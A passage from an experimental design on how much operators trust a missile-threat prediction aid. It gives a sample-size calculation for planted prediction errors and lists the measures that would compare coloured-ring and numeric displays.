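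This would take more people than the pilot studies of coloured bands. Suppose that 60 per cent of ring users and 40 per cent of those with numbers would follow a wrong prediction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with one planted error per person, the researchers would need about 94 operators in each group. Planting six errors per operator would help, though less than sixfold, because the same person tends to respond in the same way each time. If the correlation between a person's responses is 0.3, the number needed is

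94 × (1 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 ≈ 39 per group

That is almost 120 operators, compared with 16 in several of the NASA tests. If each operator flew 120 two-minute engagements, the six planted errors would make up 5 per cent of the predictions, and the flying would take four hours per person. The researchers should analyse each person's first planted error separately, because only the first is sure to be unexpected.

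| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of operators who turn in the wrongly marked direction | Whether colour or numbers lead people into danger |
| Share who turn in a safe direction when the prediction is right | Whether a design helps only by making people distrust everything |
| Difference in reliance between familiar and new missiles | Whether trust follows the aid's actual reliability |
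| Eye movements to the intelligence note | Whether operators missed the evidence or saw it and dismissed it |
| Answers during unannounced freezes | What operators know about the missiles themselves |
| Time from launch to turn | What checking costs |
| True miss distance and mission result | Whether the aid is worth having despite its errors |

A fourth group could use the redesigned ring. Its operators should follow fewer wrong greens than those with the original ring, and nearly as many right ones. If they also followed substantially fewer right ones, the redesign would have the same fault as a general warning.
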